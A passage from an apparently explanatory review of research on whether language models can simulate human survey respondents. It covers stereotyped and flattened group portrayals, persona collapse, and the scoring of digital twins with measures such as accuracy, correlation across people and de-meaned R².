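The role result is the most reliable, because managers and other employees differed significantly on seven of the 12 scales. The average model matched this difference closely, but the most reactive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, doubled it. The education result agrees in direction with the human data, but only 15 employees had stopped at secondary education, and none of the human differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gender shifts may be a mild stereotype, but a sample with only about 63 men could not have detected a real difference as small as 0.06.

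The shift from a swap is not fully comparable to the gap between human groups, because the groups may also differ in traits that the swap holds fixed. Managers, for example, may be older or better educated than other employees, which contributes to the human gap. A perfect model could therefore show a smaller shift than the human gap. An evaluator could make the comparison fairer by adjusting the human gap for the other fields in the profile.

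The audit's results are much more reassuring than those of Chen and colleagues. The subject may explain the difference, because questions about engagement at work prompt less political stereotyping than questions about gender roles. The audit's profiles were also more detailed, with 11 fields, including the person's sector and the scale of recent changes at work.

The audit also measured how alike the models were, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines several statistical properties of a set of answers. Pairs of models averaged 0.73, about the same as the median model's similarity to the human data (0.71). Averaging the answers of all 37 models gave 0.56, lower than any model alone, because averaging erased differences between respondents. Using models from several companies is therefore a poor way to recover the variety in human answers.

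### Outsiders' views and flattened groups

A portrayal can have the right average and still sound like an outsider's idea of the group. Wang and colleagues tested for this with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers checked which set of answers was more similar to texts from four models, including GPT-4, which they ran in summer 2023.

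One question was about what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Testing four models with six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the pattern held in just over half to two thirds of comparisons for women, Generation Z, nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, but not for White people. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rewrite one more positively.

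When prompted to answer as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote in one response about immigration that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn such portrayals because people rarely state their identity when they write online, and text that names a group is often written by people outside it.

They also found flattening, or loss of variety within a group. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members in almost every comparison. For example, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five categories. People sorted their own answers into these categories while GPT-3.5 sorted the models', so the sorting may explain some of the difference. But measures based on the texts themselves also showed less variety in the models' answers.

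Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the basic training objective, which rewards likely text. Post-training is a more plausible main cause, for the reasons given in the section on matching groups. If so, better training data alone might not restore the variety.

### Persona collapse

Flattening can also affect a whole simulated population. *The Chameleon's Limit* describes persona collapse, in which many different personas give similar answers. The researchers gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them complete a 44-question personality test. They compared the results with those of 2,058 Americans on three measures:

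- Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them, where "close" depends on how near their human neighbours are.
- Uniformity is about 0.5 when respondents are spread irregularly, as people are, and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters.
- Complexity estimates how many independent ways there are in which similar respondents differ.

| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
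|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, chose the middle option in 84% of its answers. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas varied more than real people did, but hardly any of them resembled a real person, so measuring variation alone is not enough. Adding more personas brought little improvement in any model.

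Models that followed their personas closely also exaggerated the differences between those personas. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each trait. In Qwen3-32B, the high and low groups differed by 13.7 within-group standard deviations, and the gap was above 6 in every model that followed its personas very closely. The researchers compare these gaps with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups, but the comparison is unfair because they defined the simulated groups by the trait being measured. If trait scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of real people would differ by about 4 within-group standard deviations, so the models exaggerated by much less than the comparison implies.

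Collapse can also hide a difference that a stereotype would exaggerate. In one study of 131 moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. This may be because politics was only one of 26 attributes, and single traits tend to lose influence in long profiles. Without human answers to the same dilemmas, it is unclear whether 0.5% is too low. The study did not include leading commercial models.

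### Remedies

Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the model's texts for Black men and women closer to what Black participants wrote, but helped less for White men and women. Lutz and colleagues found that names can reduce stereotyped wording without improving the match on survey questions.

**A higher temperature.** This made GPT-4's word choice more varied, but the text became nonsense before its meaning was as varied as people's.

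Random personas with details such as pets and favourite meals generally worked better than demographic ones when the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas. Such personas are useful for testing a product, but not for representing a group.

The evidence conflicts on whether more detailed personas help. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the distribution of personality scores closer to the human one. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer descriptions made personas less distinct from one another. Both could be true, since a simulated population can have a realistic overall distribution while its members' answers depend too little on their own profiles. In the Baltimore study, simulated residents' answers varied too little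 even with 258 earlier answers per person. For example, 85% of simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried telling models to avoid bias and showing them real people's answers, but neither closed the gap with human data.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on the training data. Fine-tuning on earlier Baltimore surveys made GPT-4.1 better at predicting which questions would get varied answers (the rank correlation rose from 0.31 to about 0.44), but the model still underestimated how much the answers would vary. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, fine-tuning for role-play reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in one model and from 0.64 to 0.56 in another.

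Bang and colleagues compared personas based on predispositions with purely demographic personas in a test of how far news framing shifts opinion. Framing shifted human opinion by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It shifted a Qwen model by 0.64 with demographic personas and by 0.39 to 0.48 with predisposition personas, which is still about four to five times the human effect.

An evaluator who has human answers to some of the questions can also use them to correct the output. If simulated gaps are typically twice the human gaps on those questions, halving the simulated gaps on similar questions should give a better estimate. This won't work where the model produces a gap that is absent from the human answers, as it did for education and government responsibility, so the evaluator should test the correction on questions not used to calculate it.

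## Scoring the match to one particular person

To predict how one particular person would answer, researchers build a digital twin, a model given hundreds of that person's earlier answers or a long interview. The evaluator scores the twin on questions left out of the prompt.

One early result was encouraging. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then gave a model each transcript and asked it to answer the General Social Survey as that person. Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals' personalities with impressive accuracy* reports that, in the original version of the study, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The study has since gone through several versions and is now called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy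 and Reduce Distortion*.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built the dataset *Twin-2K-500* by asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three waves and repeating 88 of the questions in a fourth. Digital twins of these participants, running on GPT-4.1 mini, predicted the answers to those 88 questions with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers.

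### What the ratio leaves out

The unrounded scores in Twin-2K-500 were 71.72% for the twins and 81.72% for people's second answers, so the ratio is

71.72 / 81.72 = 0.88

Dividing by the second figure makes sense, because a model can hardly be expected to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But the ratio makes weak predictions look strong. Random guessing scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of people's own consistency. A fairer figure is the share of the distance from random guessing to retest that the twins covered:

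(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 0.56

The 85% score has the same problem. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that twins given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same scale in the 2024 version, so the interviews added about 15 points.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone's mood varies, so that on any given day they have an 80% chance of answering "yes" to a question. Their answers on two different days will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by the person's consistency would give a score above 100%, even though the model has no information about the person's mood.

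### Accuracy and correlation

Toubia and colleagues score a twin by how far its answers are from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's / range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. On a yes/no question, the formula gives the share of exact matches. On longer scales it gives partial credit, which makes high scores easy to get. If people's answers are spread evenly along a slider, a twin that always predicts the midpoint scores 0.75 on average. Park and colleagues instead count exact matches on the General Social Survey, so the 85% and the 88% are not comparable.

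Correlation across people measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a question also have twins that gave higher answers. The evaluator pairs each person's answer to that question with their twin's and calculates the correlation across all the pairs. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* of how the two measures can diverge. Two people with similar demographics rate from 1 to 7 how much they feel a lack of control.

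| | First person | Second person | Average error | Accuracy | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 4 | | | |
| Twins given only demographics | 3 | 3 | 1 point | 0.83 | No, a tie |
| Twins given the full record | 3 | 5 | 1 point | 0.83 | Yes |

The full record produces the right order but doesn't reduce the error, and it raises the predicted average from the correct 3 to 4. A charity deciding whom to phone first would prefer the full-record twins, while a pollster who wants the average would do better with demographics. An assistant that answers on one person's behalf needs a low error, and neither approach has a lower error than the other.

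Park and colleagues use a third measure, which is easy to mistake for correlation across people. For each person, they correlate the person's answers with the twin's across several questions or traits. This usually gives much higher figures than correlation across people, partly because some questions get high answers from almost everyone, so even a twin that gave the average answer to every question could do well. In the current version of their study, twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on the five main personality traits. Yet their average error on the five-point scale was 0.65, the same as if they had predicted the sample average for everyone.

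### The mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran a much larger test. They invited the people in Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news story or attitudes to hiring algorithms. The researchers registered the outcomes and the main scores before collecting the data. Because the studies were new, the participants' answers could not have been in the twins' training data.

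GPT-4.1 then took the same studies once for each participant. The full-record prompt contained the person's answers to all 500 earlier questions, which came to about 128,000 characters. The researchers compared it with random answers, an "empty persona" with no information about the person, and a prompt containing only 14 demographic facts.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
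|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With the person's full record, the model reached an accuracy of 0.748, which was 0.119 higher than random answers. With an empty persona, which gave it no information about the person, it was already 0.105 higher than random. On a seven-point scale, replacing the empty persona with the full record reduced the average error from about 1.60 points to 1.51. The full record's advantage over demographics alone was not statistically significant.

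The full record clearly helped with correlation, although 0.197 is still low. (The empty persona's correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, which shifted both their answers and the model's.) Squaring 0.197 shows that the predictions can explain about 4% of the variation. Even with the best possible rescaling, they would reduce the typical error by only 2% (1 − √(1 − 0.197²)) compared with giving everyone the average answer. This is why accuracy could stay almost flat while correlation rose by a third.

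The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. On a typical outcome, their average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that surveying about ten people would give a similar error. That is within the range of 6 to 23 respondents that Bang and colleagues found for countries.

### How the twins' answers differed from people's

To test for stereotyping, Peng and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the full-record twins' answers were from three sets of answers.

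| Compared with | Average distance from full-record twins |
|---|---|
| Demographics-only twins | 0.132 |
| Empty persona | 0.175 |
| The real people | 0.252 |

The full-record twins were closest to the demographics-only twins, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that the model relied heavily on demographics and made little use of the other answers. That is plausible, but the distance from real people exaggerates the problem because human answers contain noise that no twin could reproduce. In Twin-2K-500, people's second answers differed from their first by 0.18 on average, which is also more than 0.132. A model that can extract little useful information from a record should also stay close to the demographic average, and we can't tell from these distances whether the twins did so for that reason or because of stereotyping.

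The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Whether this is a fault depends on what the twins are for. To keep squared errors as small as possible, predictions with a correlation of 0.2 should have only a fifth of the human standard deviation. If they varied as much as people do, their average squared error, in units of the human variance, would be

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6

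Giving everyone the correct average answer would score 1. If the twins' answers vary as much as real people's answers, the correlation has to exceed 0.5 before the twins have a smaller squared error than the average answer. Twins with such a low correlation therefore can't both predict individuals well and form a realistic simulated population.

Accuracy also tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Some of this may have little to do with the model. People with moderate views probably give more answers near the middle of the scale, so cautious predictions are close to their answers. Some groups also answer less consistently than others. In the current version of Park and colleagues' study, ideological groups differed by 5.2 percentage points both in the accuracy of the best-informed twins and in people's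 own consistency. The mega-study's accuracy scores don't adjust for consistency.

The model's own leanings and knowledge caused two other distortions. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts' answers did. In Twin-2K-500, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered that the United Nations has 54 African member countries, so a misleading number shown beforehand had no effect on their answers, though it did affect people's.

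A twin's knowledge of published research can also distort the results. People are often more likely to accept a choice when it is the default, and a famous study found a strong default effect for organ donation. In the mega-study, the twins showed this effect for organ donation but not on a newer test about green energy, while the human participants showed it only for green energy. A twin that reproduces a classic experiment may therefore be recalling the literature.

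### The case for the twins

Peng and colleagues found that twins had some value. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and it rose to 0.232 when they set the temperature to 0. It was higher for questions about technology, reasoning, personality and conflict, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The weaker result for politics is a problem for anyone who wants a twin to represent a person's political views, though only 12 of the outcomes were political.

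GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500 did not significantly outperform ordinary GPT-4.1 on accuracy or correlation. Shortening the record from 128,000 characters to a 13,000-character summary also made little difference.

One explanation is that the answers were hard to predict from these records by any method. To check, the researchers trained a conventional statistical model, XGBoost, separately for each outcome. Unlike the twins, it learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Its average correlation still stayed below 0.29, even when it was trained on 650 participants. The twins' correlation was about the same as XGBoost's when it was trained on 180 participants, and their accuracy was about the same as when it was trained on 75.

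The score of 0.197 is low against a maximum of 1, but it is about two thirds of what a purpose-built model achieved with 650 people's answers. For a question nobody has asked yet, the twins offer a ranking that would otherwise require a study of about 180 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) notes that a correlation between twins and people reflects both the quality of the model and the predictability of the outcome. It also warns against treating the scores of today's methods as upper bounds.

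### Twins built from other records

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports much higher correlations, using data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from up to 766 answers each and tested them on 183 other questions, using three open models that run on a single graphics processor. The best accuracy was 0.788, with Gemma 4, and the best correlation was 0.590, with Qwen 3. At that correlation, well-scaled predictions would reduce the typical error by 19%, compared with 2% in the mega-study.

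The record also mattered more. In one setup, Qwen 3's accuracy was about 0.65 with no persona, 0.706 with basic demographics and 0.762 with the full record. Its correlation rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with the full record. Its answers also varied about as much as people's, so a model's answers don't have to be less varied than those of the people it simulates.

Most of the difference from the mega-study probably comes from the questions. Only seven of the German test questions (3.8%) were about attitudes, values and personality, while about two thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income. The researchers removed near-duplicate questions and then split the rest at random, so the record usually contained other facts about the same part of a person's life. It is easier to infer a person's housing costs from their income and home than to infer their reaction to an unfamiliar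 news story from a personality test. The study is good evidence that twins can fill in missing facts, but it provides little evidence about how well they match viewpoints, since so few questions tested this.

It also compares ways of writing the prompt. At full length, listing a person's original questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary for all three models. For example, one respondent chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary included only that she does not get annoyed, not how strongly she had answered. Letting the model reason before answering tended to improve correlation but hardly changed accuracy. Choosing the questions on which people differ most was no better than choosing questions at random.

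Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy on the original tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%, no real improvement on GPT-4.1 mini's 71.7%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Correlations across questions for one person were medium to large, so an evaluator who reported only those would have reached a much more favourable conclusion.

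Accuracy also did not show which model behaved most like people in experiments. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 well-known effects, while two older DeepSeek models with slightly higher accuracy reproduced 7 each. One question described a vaccine that had a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins on five of the models.

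For predicting personality, the relevance of the information mattered more than the amount. A subset of answers closely related to the five traits worked nearly as well as the full record, and sometimes better. Zhang and Ma also tried correcting the twins' answers afterwards. Adjusting each question's average brought the twins' overall results closer to people's but had little effect on the correlation across people. Making the twins' answers match the human distribution lowered that correlation. The group-level corrections described in earlier sections therefore don't fix twins that fail to capture differences between individuals.

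### A test of a newer model

The strongest results for twins come from the current version of Park and colleagues' study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method picked a person's exact answer across 150 General Social Survey questions.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographics | 60.4% |
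| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller open model, same information, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics scored barely one point higher than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Using the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. If scores were divided by that consistency, the demographic twins would get 76% and the best-informed Claude twins 92%, which again makes the weak method look fairly good.

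Park and colleagues repeated two of the mega-study's tests and got the opposite result when the twins had rich records. Twins given only demographics agreed with a simulation that had no personal information 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with that simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. They also agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction from demographics. Their answers had 87% of the human standard deviation, up from 70% with demographics alone.

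A better model may explain part of the reversal, but probably not all of it. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, matched 69.0% of answers with the same information and no fine-tuning. The record was also much closer in content to the test. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

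The extra information didn't help where the record was less relevant. In five economic games played for real money, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the sample average would have given 0.28. With either record, the twins' choices were closer to the ones that earn the most money than people's choices were.

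Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it, so they have a financial interest in the result, though they collected the data before the company existed. The original registered plan also didn't include the twins that combined interviews and surveys. Neither the financial interest nor the change of plan is enough to dismiss the 12-point gain over demographics, but an independent replication would be valuable. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the mega-study's public data would also help show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

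### Designing a test for twins

The results suggest that a twin's score depends heavily on how closely the test questions resemble the record. An evaluator should therefore choose test questions that differ from the record as much as the questions the twin will be used to answer. If a company has customers' answers about food and wants to predict their views on a new tax, testing the twin on held-out food questions will give a misleadingly high score. When the future questions are unknown, it is best to hold out whole topics and report the scores on them separately from the scores on single questions held out from topics the record covers.

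The same model should answer the questions with no persona, with the person's demographics only, and with the person's full record. The gain from adding demographics shows how much group membership contributes, and any further gain from the full record comes from the person's own answers. Asking some participants the same questions again two weeks later shows how much of the remaining error is due to people answering inconsistently.

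Estimating a correlation across people requires a large sample, even when each person answers many questions. With 100 people, a correlation near zero on a single question has a typical sampling error of about 1/√97, or 0.10, so a measured correlation of 0.2 could easily reflect a true value of 0.05 or 0.35. The mega-study could detect the difference between 0.145 and 0.197 because it averaged over 164 outcomes, most of them with hundreds of participants. With only one participant, an evaluator can measure accuracy but not a correlation across people.

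## Separating a person's own views from the average answer

The twins in the mega-study had an accuracy of 0.748 but a correlation across people of only 0.197. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain this contrast by splitting each answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to the question, and the deviation, which is how far one person's answer lies above or below that average. A model can get most of its accuracy from item means while predicting almost nothing about the deviations.

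The invented answers below show how closely a model can match people's views using only the average answer to each question. Three people answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Person B | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Person C | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Item mean | 80 | 50 | 20 |

Suppose a model predicts 80, 50 and 20 for everyone. Three of its nine predictions are right and the other six are off by 10, so its accuracy is 93.3 out of 100. The correlation across questions is 0.97 for A and B and 1 for C, because all three people give their highest answer to Question 1 and their lowest to Question 3. But the predictions are the same for all three people, so you can't tell from them that B gave the highest answer to Question 2. Ahn and colleagues call a model with this pattern an item-mean surrogate.

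### Three levels of fidelity and the shuffle test

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a simulation can match people. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each question to match the human average. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to spread around that average as human answers do. Individual fidelity requires the prediction for each person to differ from the average as that person's actual answer does.

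| Predictions | Accuracy | Item means match | Distributions match | Individuals match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 50 and 20 for everyone | 93.3 | Yes | No | No |
| B's answers for A, C's for B, A's for C | 86.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each person's real answers | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row illustrates the shuffle test, in which the evaluator reassigns the predictions among people and recalculates the score. If the score doesn't change, it doesn't measure how well the predictions match each person. The alignment and total variation scores used for groups would be perfect before and after this shuffle. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* makes the same argument about experiments, where shuffling would also leave a simulated treatment effect unchanged.

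Accuracy falls when the predictions are assigned to the wrong people, but it falls below the score for giving everyone the same three numbers. This is another case where answers that vary too little score higher on accuracy.

Few studies have tested how closely a model matches an individual's own views. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of people, of which 52 were empirical and broadly in favour. By their criteria, 35 of the 52 tested only the average answer to each question, 11 tested the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those six reported how well the average answer would have predicted each participant's answers.

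These counts depend on a strict definition. For example, a paper that compared only one answer per person counts as testing item means. The 52 exclude 16 papers critical of the practice, including the mega-study. One of the six is the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study. The study's current version does include a similar baseline, the sample's most common answer. The best-informed twins clearly beat it.

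### De-meaned R²

To score individual fidelity, Ahn and colleagues subtract each question's human average from both the human answers and the predictions:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (human answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

They first put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100, then calculate one correlation across all person–question pairs. In the example, subtracting each question's average leaves +10, −10 and 0 for A, 0, +10 and −10 for B, and −10, 0 and +10 for C. The predictions of the model that gives 80, 50 and 20 for everyone all become zero, so it explains none of this variation.

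They applied the score to predictions from the mega-study, Twin-2K-500, and two other projects, the American National Election Studies (ANES) and SocSci210. ANES is a political survey, and SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. For SocSci210, the model had been fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments, and they tested it on the other 40.

| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
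|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

The item-mean baseline predicts each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question. It was more accurate than the model in all four cases. The median would be an even stronger constant prediction, because accuracy depends on the average absolute error, which the median minimises.

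The baseline has one large advantage because it uses human answers to the test question, which the models didn't have. A researcher with a new question doesn't have such answers either, so they can't use the baseline and may still find a model's guess valuable. The comparison shows that an accuracy of about 75 is no evidence that a model can tell people apart, but it doesn't show that simulation is useless.

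The early Twin-2K-500 result also looks weaker when compared with the average answer. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that test, the digital twins reach 89% of people's own consistency, while the item mean reaches 93%.

The de-meaned R² of 4.44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, consistent with the low correlations Peng and colleagues had already found. If answers follow a bell curve, predictions with this correlation correctly identify which of two randomly chosen people gave the higher answer about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This advantage is small but real, since the de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036% when Ahn and colleagues shuffled the mega-study predictions among participants 10,000 times.

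An average over questions can hide large differences between them. In the ANES survey, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variation in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

### How much any predictor could explain

People don't always give the same answer twice, so some of a person's deviation from the average answer may be impossible to predict. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions again about four weeks later, which makes it possible to estimate how much. Ahn and colleagues treat each deviation as the sum of a stable signal, present both times, and noise that changes.

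With the item means subtracted, the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.612. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated and equally large, only the stable signal is common to both sets, so the correlation equals that signal's share of the variation: 61.2%, with noise making up the other 38.8%. Predicting every person's stable signal exactly would therefore give a de-meaned R² of 61.2%, which is the test-retest ceiling. The twins' R² of 5.28% is about 9% of that ceiling.

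A person's own earlier answer does not reach the ceiling because it also contains noise. It explains about 0.612² = 37% of the variation in the later answers, seven times as much as the twins explained. By the same bell-curve calculation, using the earlier answers to predict which of two people gave the higher later answer would be right about 71% of the time.

The stable signal only approximates a person's views. It includes habits such as choosing high numbers, as well as answers that someone remembers and repeats, while a sincere change of mind counts as noise. The ceiling is specific to these questions and this interval, and would probably be lower over a year.

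The stable signal has two parts. If someone's stable deviations on three questions are +15, +5 and −5, their average, +5, is the person signal, a general tendency to answer higher than other people. The remaining +10, 0 and −10 are the person-by-item signal, which is specific to each question.

| | Share of the variation | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
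| Person signal | 6.4 points | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8 points | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8 points | | |

Most of what makes people's answers different is therefore specific to the question, and the model recovered only a tenth of it. The mega-study asked each question once, so to make the same estimate there, Ahn and colleagues had to assume that 61.2% of the variation was stable, as in Twin-2K-500. That gave an estimate of 9%. If only 40% of the variation in the mega-study were stable, the estimate would be about 16%.

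The person-by-item signal includes much that a group label can predict. A typical conservative is above the average on some policies and below it on others, and those deviations largely cancel out in the person signal. In the mega-study, prompts with only demographics recovered 3.1 points of person-by-item signal and no person signal. Recovering some person-by-item signal therefore doesn't prove that a model has captured anything beyond a person's group.

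The relative size of the two parts also depends on the survey questions. Across all 49 questions in the analysis, the person-by-item signal is 8.5 times as large as the person signal. On ten questions about support for government policies, it is about three times as large.

### Richer personas and other models

The mega-study's released predictions cover several kinds of prompt, so Ahn and colleagues could check how much each addition helped. The table gives de-meaned R² for GPT-4.1 at two temperature settings.

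| Information about the person | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 2.21% |
| Summary of the record | 2.50% | 3.69% |
| Full record | 4.44% | 3.05% |

At temperature 0, the full record scored twice as high as demographics. At the default temperature it helped much less, and the summary scored higher. Differences of about one percentage point can evidently come from the settings, so small gains from a new way of writing personas need testing at more than one setting. Every score in the table is far below 61.2%.

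Four other models given the full record scored between 2.19% (GPT-5) and 3.44% (DeepSeek). They all ran at the default temperature, so they should be compared with GPT-4.1's 3.05% rather than its 4.44%. Two were slightly better and two slightly worse. In Twin-2K-500, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 6.21%. These models are now old, and we can't tell from these tests whether the best current ones would do better.

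### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on human answers brought the spread of the predictions closer to the human spread, but the predictions captured less of what was specific to each person. In the mega-study data, Ahn and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with a version fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. Fine-tuning raised the spread of the predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, the signal fell from 5.7 points to 0.5 with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini.

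Some of this may reflect poor training rather than a general limit. In the mega-study, the average gap between the model's item means and the human item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points after fine-tuning, which suggests the training damaged the model. Its developers also found that it followed instructions less well.

In SocSci210, one version of the fine-tuned Qwen model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on experiments it had trained on and 0.73% on new ones. GPT-4o mini, with no such training, scored 1.50% and 1.77% on the same two sets. The Qwen model had apparently learned about the particular experiments rather than how to predict people in general. Evaluators should therefore hold out whole studies, not just some participants.

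Park and colleagues had more success. Fine-tuning their smaller open model on data from other participants helped it match more answers exactly. But exact matches also rise when a model learns which answer is most common, so some of that gain could have come from item means. Scoring the same predictions with de-meaned R² would show how much.

### What the score misses

A squared correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted deviations are the right size. In the worked example, a model that doubled every deviation would predict 100, 30 and 20 for A and still get a de-meaned R² of 100%, so the score can't show the exaggeration described in the section on stereotypes. It also can't show that a prediction is reversed. The shuffled answers in the table of fidelity levels have a correlation of −0.5 with the real ones, and squaring this gives 25%, which can look respectable. Evaluators should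 report the correlation with its sign, along with the average error.

The score can also be too low. Suppose a model predicts 70, 20 and 40 for A, 60, 40 and 30 for B, and 50, 30 and 50 for C. Every prediction is off by 20 points, but the model puts the three people in the right order on every question. Its de-meaned R² is only 16%, because its predictions are too low on the first two questions and too high on the third. Subtracting the model's own average for each question from its predictions raises the score to 100%.

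A model like this could be very useful. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* points out that a small number of human answers can correct a general shift in the predictions, but can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack. A general shift explains little of the weak result in the mega-study, where subtracting the model's own averages raised the score only from 4.44% to 5.70%.

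The choice of questions matters far more. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions about people's own support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, or about a quarter. On 29 questions outside that task, it recovered only 0.4 of 49.7 points. People's answers to those 29 questions were less stable overall but contained nearly as much person-by-item signal, so a lack of signal can't explain the difference.

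This is encouraging for simulating political views, and it makes "about a tenth" a poor summary of what the model can do on any particular subject. However, the mega-study's twins did worse on politics, perhaps because its political outcomes were less closely related to the persona's party and ideology than questions about named policies are.

### The average of everyone or the average of similar people

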